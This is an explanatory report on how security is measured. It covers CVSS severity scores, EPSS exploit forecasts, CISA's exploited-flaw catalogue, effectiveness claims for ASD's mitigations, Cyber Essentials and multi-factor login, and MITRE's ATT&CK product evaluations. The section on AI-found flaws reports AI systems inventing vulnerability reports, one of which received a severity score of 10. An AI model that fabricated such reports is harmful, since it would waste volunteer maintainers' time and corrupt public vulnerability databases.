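
### How a severity score is built

A simple count treats a trivial flaw and a disastrous one alike. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) instead gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Under version 3.1, which is still in wide use, an analyst answers eight questions about how an attacker could use the flaw and what damage could follow. If the damage stays within the component that contains the flaw, the formula is:

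impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. V is 0.85 if the attacker can attack over the internet and 0.2 if the attack requires physical contact with the machine. X is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one. P ranges from 0.85 if the attacker needs no account to 0.27 if the attack requires an administrator's account. U is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 otherwise. The score cannot exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0.

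A flaw that gives any stranger on the internet full control scores 5.87 for impact and 3.89 for exploitability. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or more count as critical.

A second flaw might do the same damage but require physical contact, a complex attack, an administrator's account and the victim's help. Its exploitability would be 0.12, about a thirtieth of the first flaw's, but its score would only fall to 6.0. The formula adds its two parts instead of multiplying them, so a flaw that hardly anyone could use still gets more than half the maximum score.

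FIRST tells users that the CVSS base score measures severity, not risk. The score contains no estimate of how often attackers will use a flaw or how much money a particular firm would lose. As the SANS Internet Storm Center points out, a flaw scoring 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous in practice than one scoring 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. CVSS has optional parts for current threats and local conditions, but firms often rely on the base score alone.

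Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised this practice in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). They argued that people want to know how much risk a flaw poses to them, but CVSS measures severity. They also found no adequate justification for the formula, which turns ordered categories such as "low" and "high" into numbers and then does arithmetic with them. Jansen had made the same complaint about security metrics in general. Spring and colleagues proposed leaving out the numbers and using the categories directly to decide what to do. CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a ranking based on experts' comparisons of 270 groups of flaws. This partly addresses the complaint about arithmetic, but the base score still measures severity rather than risk.

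### Testing the score against real attacks

Severity could still be a useful guide if attackers preferred severe flaws. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested this with a case-control study, the method doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Doctors compared people who had the disease with similar people who did not, and checked which group had smoked more. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), an earlier paper on the test, explains the analogy. The patients are flaws, the disease is an attack recorded by the security company Symantec, and the suspected cause is a high CVSS score. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched flaws on traits such as the affected software and the year, and repeated the random sampling 400 times.

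In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci concluded that patching a flaw just because it has a high score is no better than choosing flaws at random. A published, working demonstration of an attack was a much better sign, and the best was a tool for sale by criminals that used the flaw. The result depends on which attacks Symantec could detect, so it is weak evidence about careful intruders who avoided notice.

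### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will try to use a flaw within the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, mentions online and published attack code. A machine learning model compares these with records of past attacks and updates every score daily. Outsiders can check the published forecasts but not how EPSS arrives at them, because FIRST doesn't release the model or the underlying data.

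The third version of EPSS was trained on 6.4 million observed attack attempts, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). Version 5, the current one, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with version 4 on a scale where a model scores higher if it ranks attacked flaws above the others. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. On the same data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. Empirical Security helped to build EPSS, so the test isn't independent, but it does compare forecasts with later events, which nobody appears to have done for FAIR.

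EPSS forecasts attempts, whether or not they succeed. It doesn't estimate risk, because it doesn't account for the damage or a firm's other defences. An analyst using FAIR might use it to help estimate the frequency of attempts, but would still need the probability of success and the size of the loss.

Since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has taken a simpler approach, publishing a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers have already used. Federal agencies had to patch these by set deadlines but faced no penalty for missing them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The tracking site 0dayNews counts 1,812 entries and reports in its *Vulnerability Guides* that 64% scored below 9.0, so a firm that patched only critical flaws would have missed most of the catalogue.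 But the catalogue gives no warning of the first attack on a flaw, and CISA can't list a flaw if nobody has noticed attackers using it.

In May 2025 Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring, by then at CISA, proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to help find the missing entries. It uses old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already used a flaw. If p₁ to pₙ are its scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, then

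LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A flaw that scores 5% in each of twelve periods has a LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. This formula treats each period as an independent chance of attack. Suppose instead that attackers use the same one of 20 flaws every month and ignore the other 19, and that each flaw scores 5% because the model can't distinguish them. The probability for each flaw is then still 5% after a year, so LEV would be about nine times too high. Mell and Spring did not know how accurate LEV was, and asked firms with records of real attacks to help test it.

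### An example with 1,000 flaws

Suppose a firm has 1,000 software flaws and attackers will use 50 of them, close to the 5% that Jacobs and colleagues found. A rule for choosing patches can fail by missing some of the 50 or by wasting effort on the other 950. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) defines a rule's coverage as the share of attacked flaws that it catches, and its efficiency as the share of patched flaws that attackers use.

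The 2019 paper tested the rule of patching only flaws with a CVSS score of 10. It caught 41 attacked flaws and missed 235, and it selected 391 of the 6,274 flaws that nobody attacked. FIRST later published figures for two other rules, using attacks in October 2023 on about 139,000 flaws. Patching everything scored 7 or higher caught 82.2% of the attacked flaws but also selected 56.7% of the rest. Patching everything with an EPSS probability of at least 10% caught 63.2% and selected only about 1% of the rest. If these rates hold for the firm, the results are:

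| Rule | Attacked flaws patched | Attacked flaws missed | Unneeded patches | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 10 | 7 | 43 | 59 | 11% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 41 | 9 | 538 | 7% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 32 | 18 | 9 | 78% |

The broad severity rule requires 579 patches and catches 41 of the 50 attacked flaws. Patching 579 flaws at random would catch about 29, so the rule does somewhat better than chance, a slightly more favorable result than Allodi and Massacci's. The prediction rule requires only 41 patches but misses twice as many attacked flaws. A firm able to patch more could lower the 10% threshold and miss fewer.

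The table counts flaws, but the firm wants to know how many intrusions the patches prevented and what those would have cost. The table therefore doesn't show that the prediction rule removes 63% of the firm's risk. An intruder may need only one of the 18 remaining flaws, and attackers who find the first 32 patched may switch to other flaws. Insurers have come closer to measuring outcomes by checking whether firms that patch faster make fewer claims.

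The number of attacked flaws is also uncertain, because counts depend on who is looking and what they include. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, while CISA's catalogue had fewer than 2,000 entries after five years. The figures differ partly because EPSS includes automated attempts that may achieve nothing, whereas CISA requires reliable evidence of use and a clear remedy before it lists a flaw.

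### When AI systems find flaws in bulk

The number of known software flaws rose very quickly in 2026. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, Greig (2026) reports in The Record. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI discovery for the surge (The Next Web, 2026). Most of these flaws had presumably existed already, and AI made them much easier to find. The increase is therefore very unlikely to mean that the world's software became twice as dangerous in seven months.

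The research firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used only 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is not a fair comparison with the 5% of flaws that attackers usually use, because they have had less time to use the new ones. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

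But attacks have also increased. Google counted 141 flaws that became public and came under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them. If so, easier attacks after publication would raise C_pub in Rescorla's formula, which makes publishing a flaw harder to justify unless firms also patch faster.

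If AI adds another 1,000 flaws to the firm's list and attackers use 13 of them, the share of flaws under attack falls from 5% to about 3%, but their number rises from 50 to 63. At the rates in the table, patching every flaw scored 7 or more would take about 570 extra patches and catch 11 more attacked flaws. The firm could need even more patches than that, because Google found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely to let an attacker run programs on a victim's machine remotely (Kovacs 2026, *Google*), and such flaws tend to get high severity scores.

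Some of the new entries describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 entries from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws still reached the US government's database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. Software maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to read such reports before they can reject them. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports.

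Submissions to the official database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) said that it had been unable to clear a backlog dating from early 2024. The Hacker News (2026) reports that since 15 April 2026 NIST has automatically added details only for flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue, affect software that the federal government uses, or affect software that a presidential order defines as critical. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw had already supplied one. That organisation is often the software's vendor, which may prefer a low score. Other flaws are slow to reach the main list. On 5 October, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 public flaws that had no CVE record.

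Exploit forecasts are better suited to this flood of vulnerabilities than severity scores, and Anthropic has recommended one, EPSS, to firms preparing for it. But the forecasts use descriptions and severity ratings as inputs, so they may become less accurate if these are scarcer or less reliable. EPSS is also trained on past attacks. Published attack code used to be a strong warning sign, partly because writing it took skill. If AI can write such code for almost any flaw, the code will be weaker evidence of what attackers intend to do. Retraining the model can correct for this, but only after enough new attacks have occurred.

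In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to patch high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer action on lower-risk ones. Agencies may have little time to tell which flaws are high-risk. Earlier in the year an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week.

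## Claims that a few priority measures stop most intrusions

Patching is one of many controls, and few organisations can afford them all. Governments and vendors therefore recommend a few to adopt first, sometimes citing a high percentage for their effectiveness. In 2012 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, stated that four measures would have dealt with at least 85% of the intrusions it had handled the year before. Researchers who tested Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, reported a figure of 98.5%. Microsoft claimed over 99% protection from multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

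All three look like measurements of control effectiveness, but they are fractions of different things:

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | Intrusions that the four measures would have mitigated | Intrusions ASD responded to in 2011 | ASD |
| 98.5% | Software flaws that Cyber Essentials would fully or partly mitigate | 137 flaws relevant to four invented firms | The researchers |
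| 99.22% | Fall in the rate of break-ins to accounts | Rate for accounts without multi-factor login | Microsoft's own reviewers |

### Four measures and 85% of intrusions

The Australian figure comes from ASD's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), a two-page note for senior managers. The four measures are letting only approved programs run, patching applications, patching operating systems, and giving administrator powers to as few people as possible. At least 85% of the intrusions involved "unsophisticated techniques" that the four measures together would have mitigated, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of any one of them alone.

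The claim has a better basis than most ALE estimates, because ASD had responded to thousands of real intrusions since early 2010. But the note doesn't give the number of cases in 2011 or the method for judging them. ASD explained "mitigated" as making it much harder for an intruder to run malicious code or keep it running unnoticed, which is weaker than preventing the intrusion.

The denominator includes only intrusions that someone noticed. Careful intruders are the most likely to go unnoticed and the least likely to be stopped by basic measures. Suppose ASD handled 1,000 intrusions, of which the four measures would have mitigated 850, and another 500 went unnoticed, of which the measures would have mitigated 100. The true share would then be 950 out of 1,500, or 63%.

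The figure changed as people repeated it. ASD's *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, which explains why the government made the measures compulsory for its agencies, applies the 85% to intrusion techniques instead of intrusions. The two percentages can differ widely. Measures that block 17 of 20 techniques block 85% of techniques, but they block only half of intrusions if the other three techniques account for the rest. Ivanti, a software vendor, went further and promised an 85% reduction in "cyber security risks".

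Risk also depends on what each intrusion costs. Suppose that 85 of every 100 intrusions are simple ones costing $10,000 each, and the other 15 cost $200,000 each. Stopping all the simple ones would prevent $850,000 of the $3.85 million in losses, or 22%.

### What blocked attackers do next

An analyst who looks back at an intrusion through an unpatched program can see that a patch would have closed that way in. The analyst can't see what the intruder would have tried next. If the four measures block 85 out of 100 intrusions and half of the blocked attackers succeed another way, 42.5 of the 85 happen anyway. The reduction is then 42.5%. In general,

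reduction = b × (1 − s)

where b is the share of intrusions that the measures block and s is the share of blocked attackers who find another way in. With b at 85%, the reduction is 76.5% if s is 10%, and only 8.5% if s is 90%.

ASD could not observe s in its case files, and s surely varies with the attacker. A criminal who wants any easy victim may give up and attack another firm, while a spy who wants one ministry's files will probably try again. ASD's note was about targeted intrusions, so s may have been large. The intruders' use of simple techniques doesn't show that they lacked better ones, since they didn't need a difficult method while an easy one worked.

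Some attackers are persistent. Google's *New research* (2019) describes criminal groups that offer to break into a single account for about $750. If the victim ignores their first deceptive email, they may keep trying for more than a month.

### Cyber Essentials and the 137 flaws

Cyber Essentials sets out concrete steps for basic security, such as installing patches, and firms need it to win certain British government contracts. Woods and Seymour describe in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* how Such and colleagues tested the scheme in 2019. They invented four firms with computer networks and drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of 10,000 real ones. The scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of the 137 flaws that could have affected at least one of the firms.

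This is useful evidence that the controls cover a wide range of flaws, but nobody attacked the four firms, and partial mitigations count the same as complete ones. The result also depends on the assumption that firms install patches promptly, which they often don't. Suppose 100 of the 135 mitigated flaws could be mitigated only by patching, and a real firm had installed 70% of those patches before attackers arrived. It would have mitigated 105 of the 137 flaws, or 77%.

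The sample was also random, and attackers use only about 5% of known flaws, so a sample of 137 would include about seven that anyone exploits. Even if the controls mitigated all seven, they could still fail against up to 35% of exploited flaws, by the exact version of the rule of three. A list of software flaws also leaves out intrusions that need no such flaw, such as those that begin with a stolen password.

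### How Microsoft arrived at 99%

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied real break-ins to business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Many victims don't report break-ins, and Microsoft couldn't check billions of accounts by hand, so the researchers used an epidemiological method for estimating underreported behaviour such as drug use.

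They began with accounts that had shown suspicious activity. Specialists examined the logs and confirmed 1,525 break-ins to accounts with multi-factor login and 15,195 to accounts without it. Random samples of all accounts then gave an estimate of how large a share of the total these confirmed cases represented. Dividing by that share produced estimates of about 59,000 break-ins with multi-factor login and 7.1 million without, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of accounts. The reduction is

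1 − 0.0079/1.0071 = 99.22%

The paper also reports that over 99.99% of accounts with multi-factor login stayed secure. By the same estimates, about 99% of accounts without it also stayed secure, so the 99.99% figure mostly shows that break-ins are rare over five months.

The 99.22% figure depends heavily on how the confirmed cases were scaled up. Each confirmed case with multi-factor login stands for about 39 break-ins, and each one without it stands for about 466. The two groups were of similar size, roughly 750 million and 700 million accounts, so the confirmed cases alone would give a reduction of about 91%. The larger multiplier may well be right, but most of the gap between 91% and 99% comes from an estimate. Employers also decide which accounts need multi-factor login. Those that require it may be more careful in other ways, or may require it because attackers target them more. All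 the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

A second test in the same paper is more convincing. Microsoft examined 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login on which attackers had tried a stolen password, and found that the second step stopped 98.6% of the attacks. These attackers had the right password and would presumably have got in without the second step, so the result doesn't depend on a comparison with other accounts, which might be different. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's phone app in about 1%.

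An older Microsoft figure is easy to confuse with these. In 2020 the company reported that 99.9% of compromised accounts had not used multi-factor login. That share depends on how many people use multi-factor login. If only 1% of accounts had a second step and it did nothing, 99% of compromised accounts would still lack it. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, a post from an industry group, credits Microsoft with finding that multi-factor login can prevent 99.9% of automated attacks, which is a much stronger claim.

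Google's results are lower, partly because they cover more determined attackers. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied the extra checks Google requires when a login seems suspicious in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. Their data included 50,867 checks shown to phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords, and 453 shown to attackers targeting particular people. Checks that used the owner's phone or another device stopped over 94% of the phishing attempts. Against targeted attacks, a text-message code stopped 76% and a prompt on the phone stopped 90%. Google also reports that no user who relied only on a security key, a small device that proves the owner's identity, fell for targeted phishing during the study.

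These percentages are for accounts known to have been attacked, so they are more comparable to Microsoft's 98.6% than to its 99.22%. They may also overstate protection against a persistent attacker. If a text-message code has a 76% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 58% chance of stopping both of two attempts.

### Why company data show a weaker effect

If multi-factor login protects accounts this well, companies that use it should make far fewer insurance claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls with its clients' claims, and multi-factor login had the weakest link to fewer claims. It still ranked last when Marsh combined three questions about how firms had set it up. Woods and Seymour note that it was still associated with fewer claims, so the two kinds of study disagree only about the size of the effect.

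The account figure and the company figure may differ partly because they measure different outcomes. A login check doesn't stop an attacker who enters through a flaw in a server. If 30% of claims began with a stolen password, a check that stopped 99% of those attacks would reduce claims by about 30%, assuming that none of the blocked attackers found another way in. Both figures could therefore be correct.

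Leaving some accounts without multi-factor login could reduce the effect further. At Microsoft's five-month rates, and treating accounts as independent, a company with 500 accounts and no multi-factor login would almost certainly have at least one account broken into. With all 500 protected, the chance is about 4%. Leaving out 25 accounts raises it to about 25%, and it would be higher still if attackers looked for the unprotected ones. Companies have practical reasons to make exceptions. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when they needed it to log in.

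Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh's clients may be large organisations with more capable attackers. These attackers can take over a victim's phone number and receive the text-message codes. Google's lower figures for targeted attacks make this plausible, although even 76% would be a large effect.

Marsh tested each control separately without adjusting for other differences between firms, and those differences could also explain the weak link. They would have to make multi-factor login look less effective than it is, for instance if firms adopted it because they faced more attacks. Other differences would have the opposite effect. In a study by Arete and Cyentia, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A login check doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in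 general. Better preparation would make multi-factor login look more effective in Marsh's data, so it can't explain the weak link.

The difference in outcomes and the gaps in coverage seem the most likely explanations, since both would arise even if Microsoft's figures were accurate. Insurers could check this by recording, for each claim, how the attacker got in and whether the account involved had multi-factor login.

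### Lists as guides to priority

A firm choosing among ASD's measures, of which there were 35 in 2012, mainly needs to know where to start, so the order matters more than the percentage. If the top four prevent 40% of intrusions and no other group of four prevents more than 10%, the firm should still start with the top four, even though the official figure is more than twice the true one. The order would be wrong only if attackers could get round the top measures much more easily than the others, or if the top measures cost far more. Patching, which accounts for two of the four, also did well in the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed.

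ASD's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents* draws on the agency's experience responding to incidents and testing government networks, and tells organisations to assess their own risks before adopting anything. In 2017 ASD expanded its four measures to eight and, as iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies* reports, extended them beyond targeted attacks. The new list, the Essential Eight, added multi-factor login, limits on macros (small programs inside Office documents), the removal of risky features from applications, and regular backups. Backups mostly reduce the damage from an intrusion, so a percentage of intrusions stopped would miss most of their value. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) warns that the list was designed for ordinary office networks and may not suit industrial equipment.

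The case for a list is weaker once a government makes it compulsory, because organisations can then comply with a poor version of a control. For example, Australia's early rules for multi-factor login did not specify which kinds of proof counted, and some agencies adopted weak forms that relied on security questions. Woods and Seymour doubt that such mandates reduce risk much.

### Compliance and the replacement of the Essential Eight

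The Australian government made the original four measures compulsory for its main agencies in 2013. In 2021 the national audit office, ANAO, found that none of the seven agencies it examined had fully implemented all four. Three had claimed full implementation of at least one measure, but two of those claims were inaccurate, including one from the Attorney-General's Department, which administered the policy.

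All eight measures became compulsory for these agencies in July 2022, at the second of three levels of maturity. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports a survey in which agencies and government companies assessed themselves. The share that met the second level on all eight measures was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. ASD had tightened the requirements in November 2023 in response to new methods of attack, so the fall in 2024 doesn't mean that security got worse. After the change, the share meeting the standard for multi-factor login dropped from 54% to 23%. It had recovered to 34% by 2025, still the lowest of the eight.

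It is also hard to isolate one control's effect because organisations tend to adopt the eight measures together. If they adopted each one independently, fewer than 1% would have met the standard on all eight in 2025, but 22% did. About two-thirds of the organisations with adequate multi-factor login met the standard on the other seven measures too. A study that compared incidents at organisations with and without adequate multi-factor login would therefore mostly measure the effect of all eight measures together.

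ASD could compare incidents across maturity levels, which would test the package more directly than judging past cases did. It responded to 408 incidents that government bodies reported in 2024–25, but its published figures don't link them to maturity levels. The comparison would need to account for under-reporting, because only 35% of respondents said they reported at least half of their incidents to ASD.

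In October 2026 ASD launched a successor, the ASD Essentials, with separate guidance for office networks, industrial equipment and cloud services. The two frameworks will run side by side during a transition, and existing legal obligations still apply. According to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, one reason for the change was that the shifting levels had made organisations appear to go backwards when their security had not got worse.

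The new framework describes results that organisations should achieve and gives them more freedom in how they achieve them. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) quotes Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine. Ralston thinks asking whether security works is better than asking whether someone ticked a box, but warns the answer will depend on the assessors' skill. Australia has just over 400 officially registered assessors, who work mainly for governments and large companies.

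## MITRE's tests of security products against known attack techniques

A firm can also judge a security product by how it performs during an attack. Few firms could stage a realistic intrusion for every product they might buy, so many rely on tests by MITRE, a US non-profit that does security work for the government. Since 2018 MITRE has replayed the methods of known attackers against commercial products in a test network and published what each product detected. Most of these products are endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems, which run on a company's laptops and servers, record what programs do, raise an alarm about anything that looks malicious, and can block it.

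MITRE calls its method adversary emulation and bases it on ATT&CK, its public catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. The catalogue sorts these actions into tactics, which are goals such as stealing passwords, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. An attacker can carry out a single technique in many ways.

### How a round runs

MITRE's analysts choose one or more attacker groups and study public reports about them. Other staff then build tools like the attackers' and arrange the attackers' techniques into a complete intrusion, as Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, an article for MITRE. Vendors volunteer for the test and know in advance which group MITRE will imitate, according to the security firm Kaspersky.

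In a detection test, the testers carry out the whole intrusion without interference and grade what each product reports at every step. In a protection test, the product may intervene, and the testers record where it stopped the attack. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, describe the grades for detection:

| Grade | What the product provides |
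|---|---|
| None | No sign of the event |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, but no alarm |
| General | An alarm that the event is malicious |
| Tactic | An alarm that also identifies the attacker's goal |
| Technique | An alarm that identifies both the goal and the method |

Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* gives the example of an attacker who runs Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. A general alarm flags the command as suspicious. A tactic alarm identifies it as an attempt to steal login details, and a technique alarm shows that the tool is taking them from the memory of a particular Windows process. MITRE also marks alarms that arrived late or appeared only after the vendor changed the product's settings and the testers repeated the test.

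MITRE publishes these results without naming a winner. *ATT&CK Evaluations*, a page from MITRE Engenuity, the foundation that used to run the programme, says there are "no scores, rankings, or ratings". The reason is that buyers have different needs. A bank with analysts on duty all night may want a full record of events, including those that raise no alarm, whereas a dental clinic with no security staff needs a product that blocks attacks by itself.

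### The rounds of 2018 and 2025

In the first round, MITRE imitated APT3, a Chinese espionage group, and tested 12 vendors' products against 136 attack steps, all on Windows computers. A product could earn several detections for one step, so MITRE recorded 1,970 detections although there were only 1,632 combinations of product and step. The total doesn't show how many steps the products missed. MITRE didn't test blocking that year and published no figures on false alarms, so a product that treated every event as an attack would have had a perfect result.

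In 2024, MITRE began recording the number of alerts and added more harmless activity to the test. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, as MITRE reports on its website.

The latest published round came out in December 2025. According to MITRE (2025), it imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving people and bypassing multi-factor login, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. Eleven vendors took part, and the attacks extended to cloud services for the first time.

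*MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, describes two detection tests and seven protection tests. One of the protection tests consisted entirely of harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from an administrator's legitimate work. In the detection tests, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, many of them low-priority alerts that an analyst might never see. Some products combine related events into a single case, so a product with fewer alerts hadn't necessarily detected less.

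### How several vendors can come first

In 2020 MITRE tested security products by imitating two criminal groups, Carbanak and FIN7, in 20 steps made up of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike advertised 100% coverage of the 20 steps. Shen and colleagues checked the published data and found that CrowdStrike's product had recorded 152 of the substeps (87%) but raised an alarm for only 64 (37%). If detecting any part of a step counts as covering it, a product could reach 100% by detecting one substep in each step, or 20 of the 174.

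FireEye's product recorded fewer substeps than CrowdStrike's, about 78%, but raised an alarm for about 90% of those, or 71% of all substeps. Both companies could therefore truthfully claim to have done better than the other, CrowdStrike at seeing the attack and FireEye at raising alarms.

Later rounds produced similar disputes. In 2022 only SentinelOne detected 108 of 109 substeps, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). But a TechSpective article (2022) credited Cybereason with the best results in the history of the evaluations, and invited readers to a Cybereason webinar. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting events their products had recorded without raising an alarm. In 2025 Sophos advertised alerts for 100% of the substeps, and disclosed in a footnote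 that the figure came from the run after changes to its settings. ESET advertised the lowest volume of incidents and unnecessary alerts.

Many of these claims can be true at once. MITRE does not rank the products, so the vendors' marketing departments do, and each can choose whether to compare them on visibility, alarms, detail, speed, alert volume or blocking. John Jiang, a researcher at the participating vendor CyCraft, acknowledged in *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* that each vendor could be a winner.

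Outsiders have struggled to summarize MITRE's results well. In Forrester's *Initial Thoughts From Round 2 Of MITRE's Enterprise ATT&CK Evaluation*, an analyst who had published a "simple score" from the first round called it one of their biggest regrets. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports new vendor claims of 100% and quotes a warning from Forrester's Allie Mellen that a vendor making such a claim is probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition.

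### What the academic reanalysis found

Shen and colleagues reanalysed about 16,400 detections from the four rounds between 2018 and 2022. Products appeared to improve between 2020 and 2022, as the share of recorded substeps that triggered an alarm rose from 70% to 86% for the average technique. But the two rounds imitated different groups of attackers, so some of the rise may come from the choice of attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warns against using the tests to measure change over time.

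This effect can be large. Attackers often compress stolen files before sending them out, a technique ATT&CK lists as "Archive Collected Data". Every product detected it in 2020, but only one of 30 did in 2022. It is very unlikely that nearly all the vendors lost the ability in two years. Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too broad a unit, because attackers can carry it out using quite different procedures. A tick beside a technique on a vendor's coverage chart therefore means the product detected one version of it, and perhaps no others.

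The reanalysis also mapped which steps of the 2022 intrusion depended on earlier ones. Of the 30 products, 25 recorded enough to connect the whole attack, but blocking was less reliable. Across nine protection tests, the products stopped the attack in 152 of 193 attempts, or 79%. In the weakest Windows test, which involved copying the contents of a disk and the system settings, 12 of 22 products blocked the attack. An administrator might do the same things for good reasons, and MITRE had cut these steps out of a longer intrusion, so the products lacked the earlier evidence that would have made the steps look suspicious. The test may therefore have understated what the products could do.

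A high blocking rate can include late responses. In one scenario, 21 of 22 products eventually stopped an intruder who had logged in with a stolen password and downloaded a malicious program. Only about half acted when the program started and contacted its controller. The others acted only after it had begun collecting information.

### What coverage leaves out

Coverage of known techniques is a proxy measure. To estimate the share of attacks a product would stop at a particular firm, an analyst would need

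share stopped = q × t + (1 − q) × u

where q is the share of the firm's attacks that resemble MITRE's script, t is the product's success rate against those attacks, and u is its success rate against all others. Suppose t is 95% and u is 50%. If half of the attacks resemble the script, the product stops 72.5% of them. If only a tenth do, it stops 54.5%. MITRE's tests provide evidence about t, but they don't estimate q or u.

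New techniques are part of u. MITRE builds its scripts from documented intrusions, so they can't include a method that nobody has yet caught an attacker using. Two products with identical results could differ greatly in how well they handle such a method.

Even t comes from unusually favourable conditions, because vendors can prepare for a named group and adjust their products during the test. Techzine reports that in 2024 some vendors chose settings that turned harmless noise into alerts, which would overwhelm a real security team. Suppose a product raises 400 alerts a day and the firm's analysts can examine only 100, chosen at random. They have a 25% chance of noticing an intrusion that causes one alert and a 76% chance of noticing one that causes five, even though the product detected both. A covert test of a firm's working defence would include its own staff and settings.

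MITRE's testers also follow their script whatever the product does, whereas a real intruder can change method. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group, gives the example of a rule that detects a malicious file by its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. An attacker can evade that rule by changing one byte of the file. Rules that detect behaviour the attack depends on are much harder to evade. The detection grades measure only how much a product reports about an event, so both kinds of rule can earn the same grade.

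### MITRE's case for the tests

MITRE doesn't claim to measure how much a product reduces risk. It cautions that results come from a controlled environment and may not reflect performance in every real one, a standard caveat that Field Effect (2026) reproduces in a press release. Clancy describes the aim as comparing how well individual products detect a particular attacker. Trifiletti adds that the tests help buyers find a suitable product and help vendors improve their products.

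This answers most of the objections above, because they apply to claims that MITRE doesn't make. The benefit to vendors is plausible, since a missed step shows them what to fix. Rising scores are weaker evidence of that benefit, because scores would also rise if vendors had only learned to prepare for the test. MITRE could distinguish between these explanations by adding an unannounced attack.

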